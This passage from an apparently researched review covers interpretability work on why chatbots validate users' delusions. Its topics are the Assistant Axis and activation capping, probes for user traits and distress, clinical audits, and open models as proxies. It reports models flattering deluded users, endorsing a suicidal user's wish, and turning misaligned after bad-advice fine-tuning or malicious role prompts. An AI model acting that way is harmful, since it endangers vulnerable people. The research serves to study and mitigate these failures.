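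Behavioural tests alone were unlikely to suggest this link. Someone asking why a chatbot validates false beliefs would probably look at warmth, agreement or praise, and audits usually score validation and malice separately. If an auditor found that both scores rose together across many models, poor training in general would be an obvious explanation. The internal finding suggests more specifically that exaggerated, emphatic language might contribute to both. Researchers could now easily test this idea through behaviour alone, by instructing a chatbot to write in a measured tone and checking whether it validates fewer false beliefs.

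The finding is far from explaining delusional conversations. Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not say what the beliefs were, so these may have been ordinary mistakes or opinions. Language models also played all the users. The 40% figure comes from adding the latent to a model that was behaving well, so it shows that the latent can cause validation, but not that it is the usual cause. The attribution scores are better evidence about the usual cause because they depend on how active the latent was when the model wrote its own bad replies, but they are approximate. The strongest evidence would be a large drop in validation after removing only this latent from the model that had the problem.

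A latent that becomes less active might matter too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the latents whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. The latent with the largest drop is normally most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every affected model, and fewer than 1% of replies were incoherent. But suppressing latents like this in the original model often did little to make it misaligned. So losing the assistant's character may remove a protection but not be enough to cause bad behaviour.

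### How researchers compute the Assistant Axis

Chat training teaches a model to play one character, a helpful assistant, out of the many it could imitate. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this character in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They wanted to measure how far a model had moved from that character at any point in a conversation.

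They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. With five prompts per role and 240 questions, each model gave 1,200 answers in every role. A judge model removed the answers that did not fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They also recorded answers to the same questions from the model's default assistant. The axis is a difference-in-means:

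Assistant Axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations across the other roles

The subtraction would give a direction even if the assistant had no special place among the roles. But Lu and colleagues chose it because of an earlier step, in which they used only the answers given in those roles to look for the direction along which the roles varied most. Consultants and evaluators were near one end of this direction, ghosts and bards were near the other, and the default assistant was close to the consultants' end. At the middle layer of each model, the direction's cosine with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71. The contrast between the assistant and other roles therefore seems to be a major one inside these models. The Assistant Axis may not be the only direction that would work, though. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis and treats it as a measuring scale,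 not as a unique direction for the assistant.

Steering the models away from the assistant persona made them more willing to take on other identities. Qwen, for example, invented birthplaces and years of professional experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. This prose resembles the chat logs of people with delusions, in which chatbots claimed to be sentient and found cosmic importance in the user's ideas.

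### Which conversations move a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues then had three other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code and mostly did so when helping with writing, but they moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Replies were most likely to be far from the assistant end after messages in which the user disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, or asked it to write in a particular voice.

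*ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on long coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially out of character, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Condensing the earlier part of the session did not reliably undo the drift.

The evidence that drift builds up gradually is mixed. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where it was before. If so, changing the subject should bring a model back, and in one of their examples, a run of practical questions did return Qwen to the assistant's range. However, their regression did not include the model's earlier position, and the user's latest message is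 partly a response to earlier replies, so some build-up remains possible.

Distance from the assistant also predicted harmful replies, but only moderately. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The first reply's position on the axis had a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52 with the rate of harmful second replies. Harmful replies very rarely followed a first reply near the assistant end, but sometimes followed one far from it. The axis measures how far a model has moved from the assistant but not which character it has moved towards. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

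### Limiting the activations

To keep a model in character, Lu and colleagues used a method they call activation capping. If v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the chosen limit, each capped layer changes the activations h as follows:

h' = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Despite the name, this sets a minimum. If h = (1, 2), v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 3, the activations reach 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2 along the axis, which is 0.8 below the minimum. The method adds 0.8 × v, giving (1.48, 2.64), which reaches exactly 3. If the activations had reached 3.5, the method would not have changed them. Ordinary steering adds the same vector whether or not the model has drifted.

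The researchers capped eight layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama, then replayed conversations in which the models had behaved badly, keeping the user's messages the same.

| Simulated conversation | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| User believes they are awakening Qwen's consciousness | Called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind" and dismissed a relative's concern | Hedged about AI consciousness and did not reinforce the belief |
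| User withdraws from other people and confides only in Qwen | Promised to be with them forever and missed a possible allusion to suicide | Offered support and suggested connecting with others |
| User grows attached to Llama, then expresses suicidal thoughts | Endorsed the wish to leave the world behind | Recognised serious distress |

In the first conversation, Qwen began cautiously but became more encouraging as the user kept pushing back, while its activations moved away from the assistant end of the axis. Capping the activations changed the reply, which is evidence that this movement contributed to the validation. But each case is a single conversation that the researchers selected for its bad outcome and also used to confirm their choice of settings. The delusion was also about the chatbot itself, the kind of subject that moves a model most along the axis. A model might validate a user's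 belief in hidden codes in the news with hardly any such movement.

The cap can also have no effect. *Social Priors* (2026) studied versions of Qwen 3 32B fine-tuned on descriptions of AI users. These versions had drifted away from the assistant end of the axis and strongly endorsed the worldview in their training material. Capping them along the axis did not reduce this endorsement. Drift can evidently accompany a behaviour without causing it, so researchers have to test the cap on each behaviour they want to explain.

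### What the cap costs

Lu and colleagues measured the benefits and costs of capping on larger samples. They used 1,100 prompts designed to get harmful answers by assigning the model a malicious role. They report that the cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, while Anthropic, where some of them work, puts the reduction at roughly 50%. The figures for each model in *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a news article about the research, fit the lower estimate. The harmful share fell from 83% to 41% in Qwen and from 65% to 33% in Llama. Across the two models, more than a third of replies were still harmful with the cap.

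The capped models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Qwen's mathematics score rose from 81% to 83%, and Llama's emotional intelligence score rose from 83.1% to 84.1%. The emotional intelligence test has only 171 problems, so a one-point change is weak evidence of a real difference.

These results probably overstate the method's benefits somewhat, because Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and limits and chose the best using the same kinds of test. None of the tests covers fiction or role play, where a user may want the model to play a character other than the assistant. The limit was also close to the assistant's average position. If about half of the assistant's ordinary replies fall below that average, the cap will alter many replies that had no problem, even though Anthropic describes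 the method as a light-touch intervention.

A cap that works in English may not work in other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built separate directions for the assistant's character in different languages. Their average cosine similarity to the English Assistant Axis was 0.73 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.60 for those with little. A developer would need to check the cap in each language the product supports.

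### Three candidate causes

The provocative latent and the Assistant Axis may partly represent the same thing. Lu and colleagues found that "dramatic" and "subversive" are among the traits furthest from the assistant, so a model that moves away from the assistant's character may also become more provocative. But the two findings come from different models, and nobody has measured the angle between the two directions in the same model.

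The third possible cause is the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier replies. This was the largest accumulated influence in the chat logs that Mehta and colleagues analysed. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found a similar problem in everyday use. In about 14% of the turns in 150 conversations, GPT-5.2 relied too heavily on what it had already written, for example by confusing a new location in a story with an earlier one.

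| | Provocative style | Drift from the assistant | Consistency with earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best evidence | Attribution on 148 pairs, then steering | Capping in a few replayed conversations | Order of messages in 19 people's logs |
| Main weakness | Beliefs may not have been delusions | Few cases, all simulated | No intervention |
| Can it explain a bad first reply? | Yes | Yes, if the first message causes the shift | No |
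| Likely repair | Train on measured replies | Cap the activations or train a more stable character | Train the model to retract what it said |

An advantage of attribution is that the researchers could look for a cause without naming one first. The capping evidence is closest to the harm, because the replies in the case studies were plainly dangerous. Only the evidence for consistency comes from real users, but unlike the other evidence, it isn't supported by an experiment. The three causes could also work together. For example, a dramatic message might move the model away from its assistant persona, and once it has written one mystical reply, consistency might keep it there.

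### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could test all three causes in Qwen 3 32B, since its axis and cap are already public. OpenAI's latent belongs to a different model, so researchers would have to find a direction for provocative replies in Qwen, perhaps by comparing heated and measured replies on subjects unrelated to delusions. They would then collect conversations in which a user's false belief grows over 20 turns and Qwen, writing its own replies, comes to validate it. DelusionEval's transcripts could supply realistic user messages.

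At the next reply, the researchers would make up to three changes:

- hold the provocative direction at its average value
- cap the activations along the Assistant Axis
- replace Qwen's earlier validating replies with neutral ones of the same length

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* removed the earlier replies altogether, but this also shortens the conversation, and Moore and colleagues found that length has its own effect. The researchers would also have to leave out user messages that respond directly to a replaced reply, such as "I'm glad you agree".

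These are invented rates of validation for the simplest outcomes, where one cause accounts for nearly all of it.

| Change | Provocative style is the cause | Drift is the cause | Consistency is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Provocative direction held at average | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Cap on the Assistant Axis | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Earlier replies made neutral | 60% | 60% | 10% |

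Real results would probably be less tidy, so the researchers should test all eight combinations of the changes. Suppose that neutral replies and the cap each reduce validation to 30% on their own. If using both also leaves it at 30%, the earlier replies probably increase validation by moving the model away from the assistant, and either fix would be enough. If using both reduces it to 10%, each cause has some effect of its own, and a developer would need both fixes. Measuring Qwen's position on the axis with the replies replaced and the cap off would help confirm which explanation is right.

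As in other steering experiments, the researchers should compare each internal change with an equally large one in a random direction, and include some users whose surprising beliefs are true.

Distinguishing a 60% validation rate from a 50% rate with 80% power takes about 385 independent replies per condition, or roughly 3,100 across the eight conditions. Replies from the same conversation are not independent, so the researchers would need many different conversations, which are much harder to obtain than more replies. They could begin with the neutral replacements, which require no access to the activations and would also work on commercial chatbots.

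## How models represent a user's traits and vulnerability

A chatbot might harm a vulnerable user because of what the model has inferred about him, as well as because of its own style and earlier replies. If the man with the headlines writes like someone young, frightened and alone, the model may estimate those traits and adjust its reply to them. This would explain the harm only if the model forms such an estimate and uses it, and the resulting reply makes him worse off.

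### Reading a user's age, gender, education and income

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for internal representations of the user in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. They found no suitable conversations with users whose traits were known, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations, each with a role-played user who was assigned an age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status.

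The researchers then trained two sets of linear probes. For the reading probes, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation and used the activations after it. For the control probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's last message. The reading probes were 94–98% accurate and the control probes 91–96%.

To test whether the model could use this information, the researchers steered it along the probes' directions while it answered 30 questions per trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 then tried to identify which answer in each pair came from which of two opposite settings of the trait. It succeeded for 93–100% of the questions with the control directions and 80–93% with the reading directions, so the reading probes gave weaker steering even though they were more accurate. Llama, for example, first suggested both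 direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed that there were no direct flights when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

That answer could make a poorer user lose a day to travel. But the researchers had set the estimate themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary conversation with a poorer user would have the same result.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

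The probes' accuracy is also hard to interpret. If a role-played user mentions being pregnant, a program that only counts words can guess her gender. A probe that does no better than this program shows only that the activations contain information about the user's words, which is unsurprising.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the score that a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input, in this case counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. The ceiling is the best possible score from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is:

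U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender, the floor is 0.92 and the reading probe scored 0.94. The ceiling is unknown, so Garg sets it to 1. This gives U = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25, or 0.27 with unrounded scores, so the probe recovered about a quarter of what the word counts missed. However, the floor has a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.94, and U would be 0.45 with a floor of 0.89 and 0 with a floor of 0.94. Because the floor is so close to the ceiling, comparing the scores directly is safer.

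| Trait | Text-only floor | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe falls within the confidence interval of its floor, and every control probe falls below its floor. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama, its accuracy for gender dropped to 0.76, so some of the clues it had learned were about GPT-3.5's style rather than the user.

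These data cannot establish whether Llama has an internal picture of its users, because the role-played users were supposed to reveal their traits and almost any method would have scored well. Other probes pass the same test easily. For example, a probe of the largest Llama-2 model for the locations of places around the world scored 0.91 against a floor of 0.61, which gives U = 0.77.

The floor also matters to a company that wants to detect vulnerable users. If counting words works as well as reading activations, the company can count words instead, which is cheaper and doesn't require access to the model.

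### Real users and their topics

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit clue about the user. On similar prompts, the probes scored 0.98–0.99 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every category equal weight. They scored only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations, where users seldom state their traits. Probes trained on natural conversations reached 0.70–0.72, so these models do seem to hold an estimate of the user's traits that probes can read. But the probes were predicting what the model would answer if asked about the user, and that answer may be wrong.

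Holmov and colleagues also tested whether the estimate affects replies. They compressed it into 128 numbers and learned how to insert these into a copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing the numbers changed 78% of the model's answers about the chosen trait, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random change. Lowering the user's inferred income produced cheaper travel suggestions, and changing the user's inferred intent affected whether a model refused the same harmful request. The edits were not very selective, since they also changed 37% of the answers about other traits.

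These experiments show that a model can use an estimate of its user, but it is less clear how much such estimates matter in ordinary use. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took real conversations with people of different backgrounds and added the same factual question to the end of each. Two open models' answers varied with the person's ethnicity, gender and age, in some subjects on more than half of the questions. Kearney and colleagues attributed this variation to hidden inferences about identity.

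Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, largely repeated the experiment but recorded the models' actual answers instead of shifts in probability, which the earlier research had measured. The differences between groups were small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the two furthest groups were about $360 apart on average, while two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000. The models were also poor at inferring users' traits. When Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, predicted seven traits from real conversations, it did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency.

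The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's demographic group did. People who had discussed luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and people who had discussed budgets or looking for a job got lower ones. In Gemma 3 12B, the recommendations for two users who had discussed different topics differed by an average of $1,678 if the users were in the same demographic group and $1,681 if they were not.

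Topics can act as a proxy for demographics because groups talk about different things. Younger users discussed job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Removing the model's estimate of age might therefore change those recommendations very little. The same could be true of vulnerability. A chatbot that answers a sleepless user differently may be responding to the subject of sleep rather than to an estimate of the user's health.

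### What models assume users want

A model's estimate of what a user wants is probably more relevant to harm than its estimate of the user's age or income. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what the writer of a message was probably looking for. They call the answers "assumptions" as shorthand, without claiming that models have beliefs. For messages about personal dilemmas and conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation".

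The researchers had models score each message on nine assumptions, including that the user wants emotional support, wants information, or is in the right. They trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models, then steered the models along the probes' directions. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support or validation generally made replies more validating, while strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information made them less validating. Contrary to one prediction, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the models hedge more. Steering had weak effects on factual sycophancy, which fits the evidence that factual sycophancy has partly separate causes.

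Steering the assumptions also reduced sycophancy about as much as steering sycophancy directly, with less damage to the replies. An automated measure of reply quality fell by about 10% at worst with the first method and by more than 50% with the second. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumptions are an intermediate step in producing sycophancy. But they acknowledge that another internal state could be responsible, or that the directions could track wording that tends to accompany these assumptions.

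They also suggest why the assumptions might be wrong. People read questions that hinted at a wish for reassurance. When the question was addressed to another person, 94% thought the asker wanted emotional support or validation. When people imagined putting the question to an AI system, 58% expected that kind of reply. Models learn mostly from conversations between people, so they may offer more comfort than their users expect. Because 58% is still a majority, a model that assumes such users want reassurance will often be right, but it can harm them anyway.

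The researchers applied the same scoring to eight long transcripts from six people whose chatbots had drawn them into delusions. The assumptions linked to sycophancy grew stronger as the conversations went on according to GPT-4o and Gemini, but weaker according to Llama-3.3-70B. The stronger assumptions may also have been accurate, because someone who is withdrawing from friends may really want more companionship from a chatbot.

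### Probes for distress, suicidal thoughts and delusions

Researchers have done much less work on the states that worry clinicians most. Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) studied one of these, distress, in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*. They split 472 Reddit posts into fragments and sent them one at a time to two open models, as if the writer were gradually opening up. At each turn, a probe classified the model's estimate of the user's distress as none, mild, or at least moderate.

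As users' estimated distress rose from the lowest level to the highest, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's replies that taught the user something fell from 35.8% to 8.3%. The second model, OLMo-3-7B, showed a similar decline. In one conversation, a 16-year-old whose girlfriend was pregnant asked what to buy and where to find parenting courses. Llama gave some practical advice and ended by telling him he would be "an amazing dad". Validation also rose with distress in Llama's replies, from 28.4% to 59.4%, but not in OLMo's. Human raters often disagreed about what counted as validation.

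These are correlations, so the model may be responding to the wording of distressed messages without using the estimate that the probe reads. Researchers could test this by steering the model to lower the estimate and seeing whether the explanations return. The estimate was also higher than human ratings of the same posts, so if the model relies on it, some people who are only mildly upset will get comfort when they need instructions.

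Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, trained probes on four small models to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The probes' AUC was 0.70–0.82 on one set of social media posts and 0.92–0.97 on another. On the harder set, they tended to miss figurative language and wrongly flag mental health campaigns and descriptions of other people's crises. The study did not compare the probes with a text-only baseline, and public posts may differ greatly from private messages to a chatbot.

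There seems to be no published probe for delusions in chatbot users. One would be hard to build, because few conversations with deluded people are available and people in very different states can use the same words. To be useful, a probe would have to distinguish the man who believes in the coded headlines from a novelist writing about such a man, and do it better than a text classifier. Sterna and colleagues note that researchers know little about how recognising psychosis changes what a model does. The idea that chatbots harm deluded users because of an internal estimate of the users' vulnerability is therefore untested.

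### An audit of vulnerability and intent

Behavioural research is further along. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* tested nine chatbots with simulated users. Each user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six intents, such as having a belief confirmed, getting permission for something risky, or relying on the chatbot emotionally. For each of the 30 combinations, the simulated user had three conversations with each chatbot, 810 in total. A language model rated from 1 to 10 how concerning each chatbot's behaviour was.

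Ratings were worst for users with psychosis or mania and best for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Healthy simulated users with the same six intents got significantly safer replies, so the intents alone did not explain the risk.

Vulnerability and intent also interacted. If their effects simply added up, the test statistic should have been near 1, but it was F(20, 540) = 17.42. For instance, users with obsessive-compulsive disorder mostly got safe replies, but not when they sought to depend on the chatbot or wanted help with a risky plan. An auditor who tested each vulnerability with only one intent could easily miss such a combination.

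The automated judge's ratings are reasonable but noisy. They had a correlation of 0.49 with 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, slightly higher than the correlation of 0.41 between two clinicians. The simulated users had instructions to draw out unsafe replies, so the audit shows where chatbots fail under pressure but doesn't measure how often they fail in ordinary use.

The researchers then replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was safer too, and over five turns its ratings were about 0.4 points better than without the change. This is some experimental evidence that chatbots stay consistent with their earlier replies. But the simulated user could also react to the safer reply, which may explain part of the improvement.

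The audit does not show that chatbots represent the user's vulnerability. A simulated user with mania writes about grand plans and sleepless nights, and a chatbot could respond badly to those messages no matter who sent them. Auditors could test whether earlier context matters by ending different conversations with the same message. If a chatbot encourages a plan to quit a job more strongly after signs of mania than after an ordinary conversation of the same length, the earlier messages affect its response. Researchers would need the activations only to find out whether this effect comes from an estimate of the user's state or from something simpler, such as the topic.

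### Inferring vulnerability to protect users

The same reply can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. For example, encouragement to start a company may be good for a healthy user but disastrous for someone who is becoming manic. A chatbot can't treat the two differently without some estimate of who it is talking to. Most of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were in a first psychotic episode, and asking users to declare a diagnosis would miss many people in that situation.

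Grok's replies to suicidal users showed that recognising the danger is not enough. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Telling the models what the posts disclosed did not reliably make their replies safer, but giving them instructions written with clinicians consistently did. If a company builds a detector without deciding how the chatbot should respond, it may collect sensitive information about its users without protecting them.

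Even an excellent detector would be wrong about most of the people it flagged. OpenAI estimates that 700 in every million users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. A detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag 665 people correctly and 9,993 incorrectly per million users, so about 94% of the flagged users would show no such signs. That many false alarms might be acceptable if the only consequence were a more careful reply, but they would be much harder to justify if the app locked the account or called the user's family.

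The privacy problem is most serious when the company saves its estimate. A note of "possible psychosis" in the app's memory is health information that the user never chose to give, and it is probably wrong. It might later reach an advertiser, an insurer or a court. The company could also use an estimate that somebody is lonely to keep them in the chat instead of suggesting that they call a friend. Deleting the estimate after each conversation would remove much of this risk, but the company could then no longer notice a user's decline over several weeks.

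Another safeguard is to tell users what the model has inferred about them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) cites earlier arguments that this is ethically necessary because the inferences may include protected traits. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that showed users the model's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status during the chat and let them change those estimates. The 19 participants, mostly students and researchers, appreciated the dashboard and felt more in control.

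The same design could fail for users with psychosis. A man who already suspects that the news is sending him messages might take a "delusional" label on his screen as further proof. Switching the label off would also remove the protection, and a common reason for wanting to switch it off is not recognizing that one is ill.

Companies can avoid some of these problems by checking the chatbot's replies instead of its users. The audit of vulnerability and intent warns against its use to predict an individual's risk. It suggests classifiers that detect early signs of risk in a conversation and soften a reply before the user sees it. Confirming that headlines contain secret instructions is a bad answer for anyone, so a check like this could stop it without a record of who is ill. The check would work less well for the encouragement to start a company, because nothing in the reply itself is wrong.

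## Open-weight models as stand-ins for closed chatbots

Companies can read the activations of their own chatbots, but outside researchers can't. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) knows of no closed model whose developer gives researchers its internal states. For Claude and the GPT-5 models, users don't even get the probabilities the model assigned to its words, as Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity*. Outsiders therefore study open models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. To apply what they find to a closed chatbot, they need three premises:

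1. The open model, or proxy, behaves like the closed chatbot in the situations that matter.
2. It does so for the same internal reason.
3. That reason survives the differences in scale, training and product.

If all three premises are true, a finding about the proxy's internals also holds for the closed chatbot. But the argument can be weak even when each premise seems likely. If the first has a 90% chance of being true, and the other two each have a 70% chance given the ones before, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 44%.

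The first premise is the easiest to check, because anyone can give both models the same conversations. It sometimes fails this check. In simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, several open models confirmed delusions far more often than GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Studying a model that often confirms delusions may not explain why another model occasionally does.

### Two models that agree on an audit

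Passing that check would not establish the second premise, because two models can get the same audit score for different reasons, as versions A and B of the invented chatbot did. Suppose an open model and a closed chatbot each compute two numbers from a user's message. The first is 1 if the user sounds certain, the second is 1 if the user flatters the chatbot, and each is otherwise 0. The open model validates the user's belief whenever the first number is 1, and the closed chatbot does so whenever the second is 1. In the auditors' scripts, the users who sound certain also flatter the chatbot, and the rest do neither, so the two models get the same score.

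| User's message | In the audit? | Open model | Closed chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and flattering | Yes | Validates | Validates |
| Neither | Yes | Does not validate | Does not validate |
| Certain only | No | Validates | Does not validate |
| Flattering only | No | Does not validate | Validates |

A researcher could stop the open model from validating beliefs by setting its first number to 0, but the same change would not stop the closed chatbot from doing so.

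A repair that works on the open model might not work on the closed chatbot, even if the same explanation is correct for both models. For example, if the closed chatbot also relied on certainty but stored it in the second number, subtracting the open model's direction, (1, 0), would leave the closed chatbot's reply unchanged.

Real models can differ like this even when the same people build them in nearly the same way. In Li and colleagues' experiments with bracket strings, the random seed helped determine which rule a model learned. They found a similar split among 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. All 79 were perfect on sentences like those in training, but on new kinds of sentence, some moved the first auxiliary verb to the front and others moved the main clause's auxiliary. Models from companies that use different data and training methods have many more chances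 to learn different rules.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

Researchers can test part of the second premise without access to a closed model's activations by deleting pieces of the input and seeing which deletions change the answer. Chlenski and colleagues did this with 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a version of Gemini, using yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured how strongly a model favoured yes over no using the log-odds, ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

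The influence of a sentence is ℓ with the sentence minus ℓ without it. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% with the sentence and 60% without it, ℓ falls from 2.2 to 0.4, so the sentence's influence is 1.8.

For a typical pair of one open and one closed model, the open model's log-odds explained 67% of the variation in the closed model's. Each sentence's influence on the open model explained only 40% of the variation in its influence on the closed one. When the researchers deleted single words instead, the figure was 17% for a typical pair of any two models, open or closed. Repeated measurements suggested that a perfect match would score at least 91%, so random noise was not the main reason for the low figures.

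Much of the models' agreement on answers came from both telling true statements from false ones, so the results don't show that models generally reach the same answers for different reasons. When the correct answer was yes, typical agreement was 50% for log-odds and 43% for sentence influence. For the other questions, it was 41% and 43%. Still, a match of about 40% is a modest basis for explaining one model by studying another.

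The open models had nearly the same attention patterns, but the attention an open model gave to a sentence typically explained less than 1% of the variation in how much that sentence influenced a closed model.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) gives another reason to distrust overall similarity. It compared activations across 16 open models on 800 problems, using a score that is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same pattern. The score averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that. Pairs of models were slightly more similar when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). Models with random weights also scored higher than trained ones, so a high score may reflect the models' architecture more than what they have learned.

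### Looking for GPT-4o's persona features in open models

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is the best direct check of a finding from inside a commercial model. OpenAI's researchers had linked the broad misbehaviour of fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o to latents for "misaligned personas", and the project looked for similar latents in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

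The researchers fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice, which also made them misbehave on other subjects. They measured the average activations just before the reply, with and without the fine-tuning, and calculated the difference. Of the 131,072 latents in a sparse autoencoder, they kept the 200 closest in direction to this difference. To see which of these affected behaviour, they steered the model with each latent while it answered 32 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to keep the cash in a lost wallet. They then chose ten latents per model by hand, using these results and the text that activated each latent most.

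Several of the latents resembled the ones in GPT-4o. One in Llama was active on prompts that tell a chatbot to play an evil character, and steering with it produced plans for mass destruction. Others were related to psychological manipulation in Llama and sarcasm in Qwen. Removing the ten latents from a single layer made misaligned replies much less common but did not eliminate them, and the models stayed coherent. The latents were also fairly stable across fine-tuning runs with three random seeds, with 145 of the top 200 in Llama and 158 in Qwen the same every time.

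Many of the latents also became more active after fine-tuning on *good* medical advice, though not as much, so part of the change may come from fine-tuning of any kind. In Llama, an autoencoder trained only on ordinary text from the web and books seemed to find fewer relevant latents than one also trained on chats. OpenAI trained its GPT-4o autoencoder only on ordinary text, but that autoencoder had 16 times as many latents and 200 times as much training text, which may have made up for the lack of chats.

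The researchers could compare the kinds of text that activated the latents and the effects of steering, but they could not line up Llama's activations with GPT-4o's. Choosing ten of 200 latents by hand also left a lot of room for confirmation bias. The project is good evidence that similar training can strengthen similar features in different model families, but much weaker evidence for claims about a particular latent or the size of its effect. It also did not test the validation of delusions, and a chatbot that confirms a user's belief in hidden codes has probably not been fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

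### Moving directions between models

If two models shared a feature in a strong sense, researchers could take its direction from one, translate it and use it to steer the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) did this with sycophancy in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models, with a separate direction in each model for every shared feature. They trained one on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then took a sycophancy vector that they had found in Llama by other means. Let cᵢ be the cosine between that vector and shared feature i in Llama, and qᵢ the direction of the same feature in Qwen. The translated vector is a weighted average over the closest features:

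v = Σ cᵢqᵢ / Σ cᵢ

For example, if two features have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 and Qwen directions of (1, 0) and (0, 2), the translated vector is (0.3, 0.2) / 0.4 = (0.75, 0.5). Steering Qwen with the translated vector produced sycophantic replies much like Llama's.

The same crosscoder also found features that seemed to exist in only one model. A feature in Qwen controlled how closely its replies followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and steering with it had almost no effect in Llama. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism that did almost nothing in Qwen. A researcher who studied only one of these models could miss a cause of the other's behaviour, or find a cause that the other lacks.

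A successful transfer needs to be checked against random directions of the same size, a control that Jiralerspong and Bricken did not run. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code, after which they often inserted code into replies unrelated to programming. Subtracting a model's own direction for this behaviour removed the code in between 21 and 51 of 115 replies, depending on the model. In three of the four models, subtracting random directions had almost no effect.

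Syed then translated the directions between models. In 6 of 12 cases, a translated direction cut the number of replies with code by between 13 and 46, but in all six, a random direction produced at least half the reduction. The translated directions may have worked mainly by disturbing the model. The sycophancy transfer used a different method and made a behaviour appear instead of disappear. Random disturbance is less likely to do that, but the random-direction control would still be worth running.

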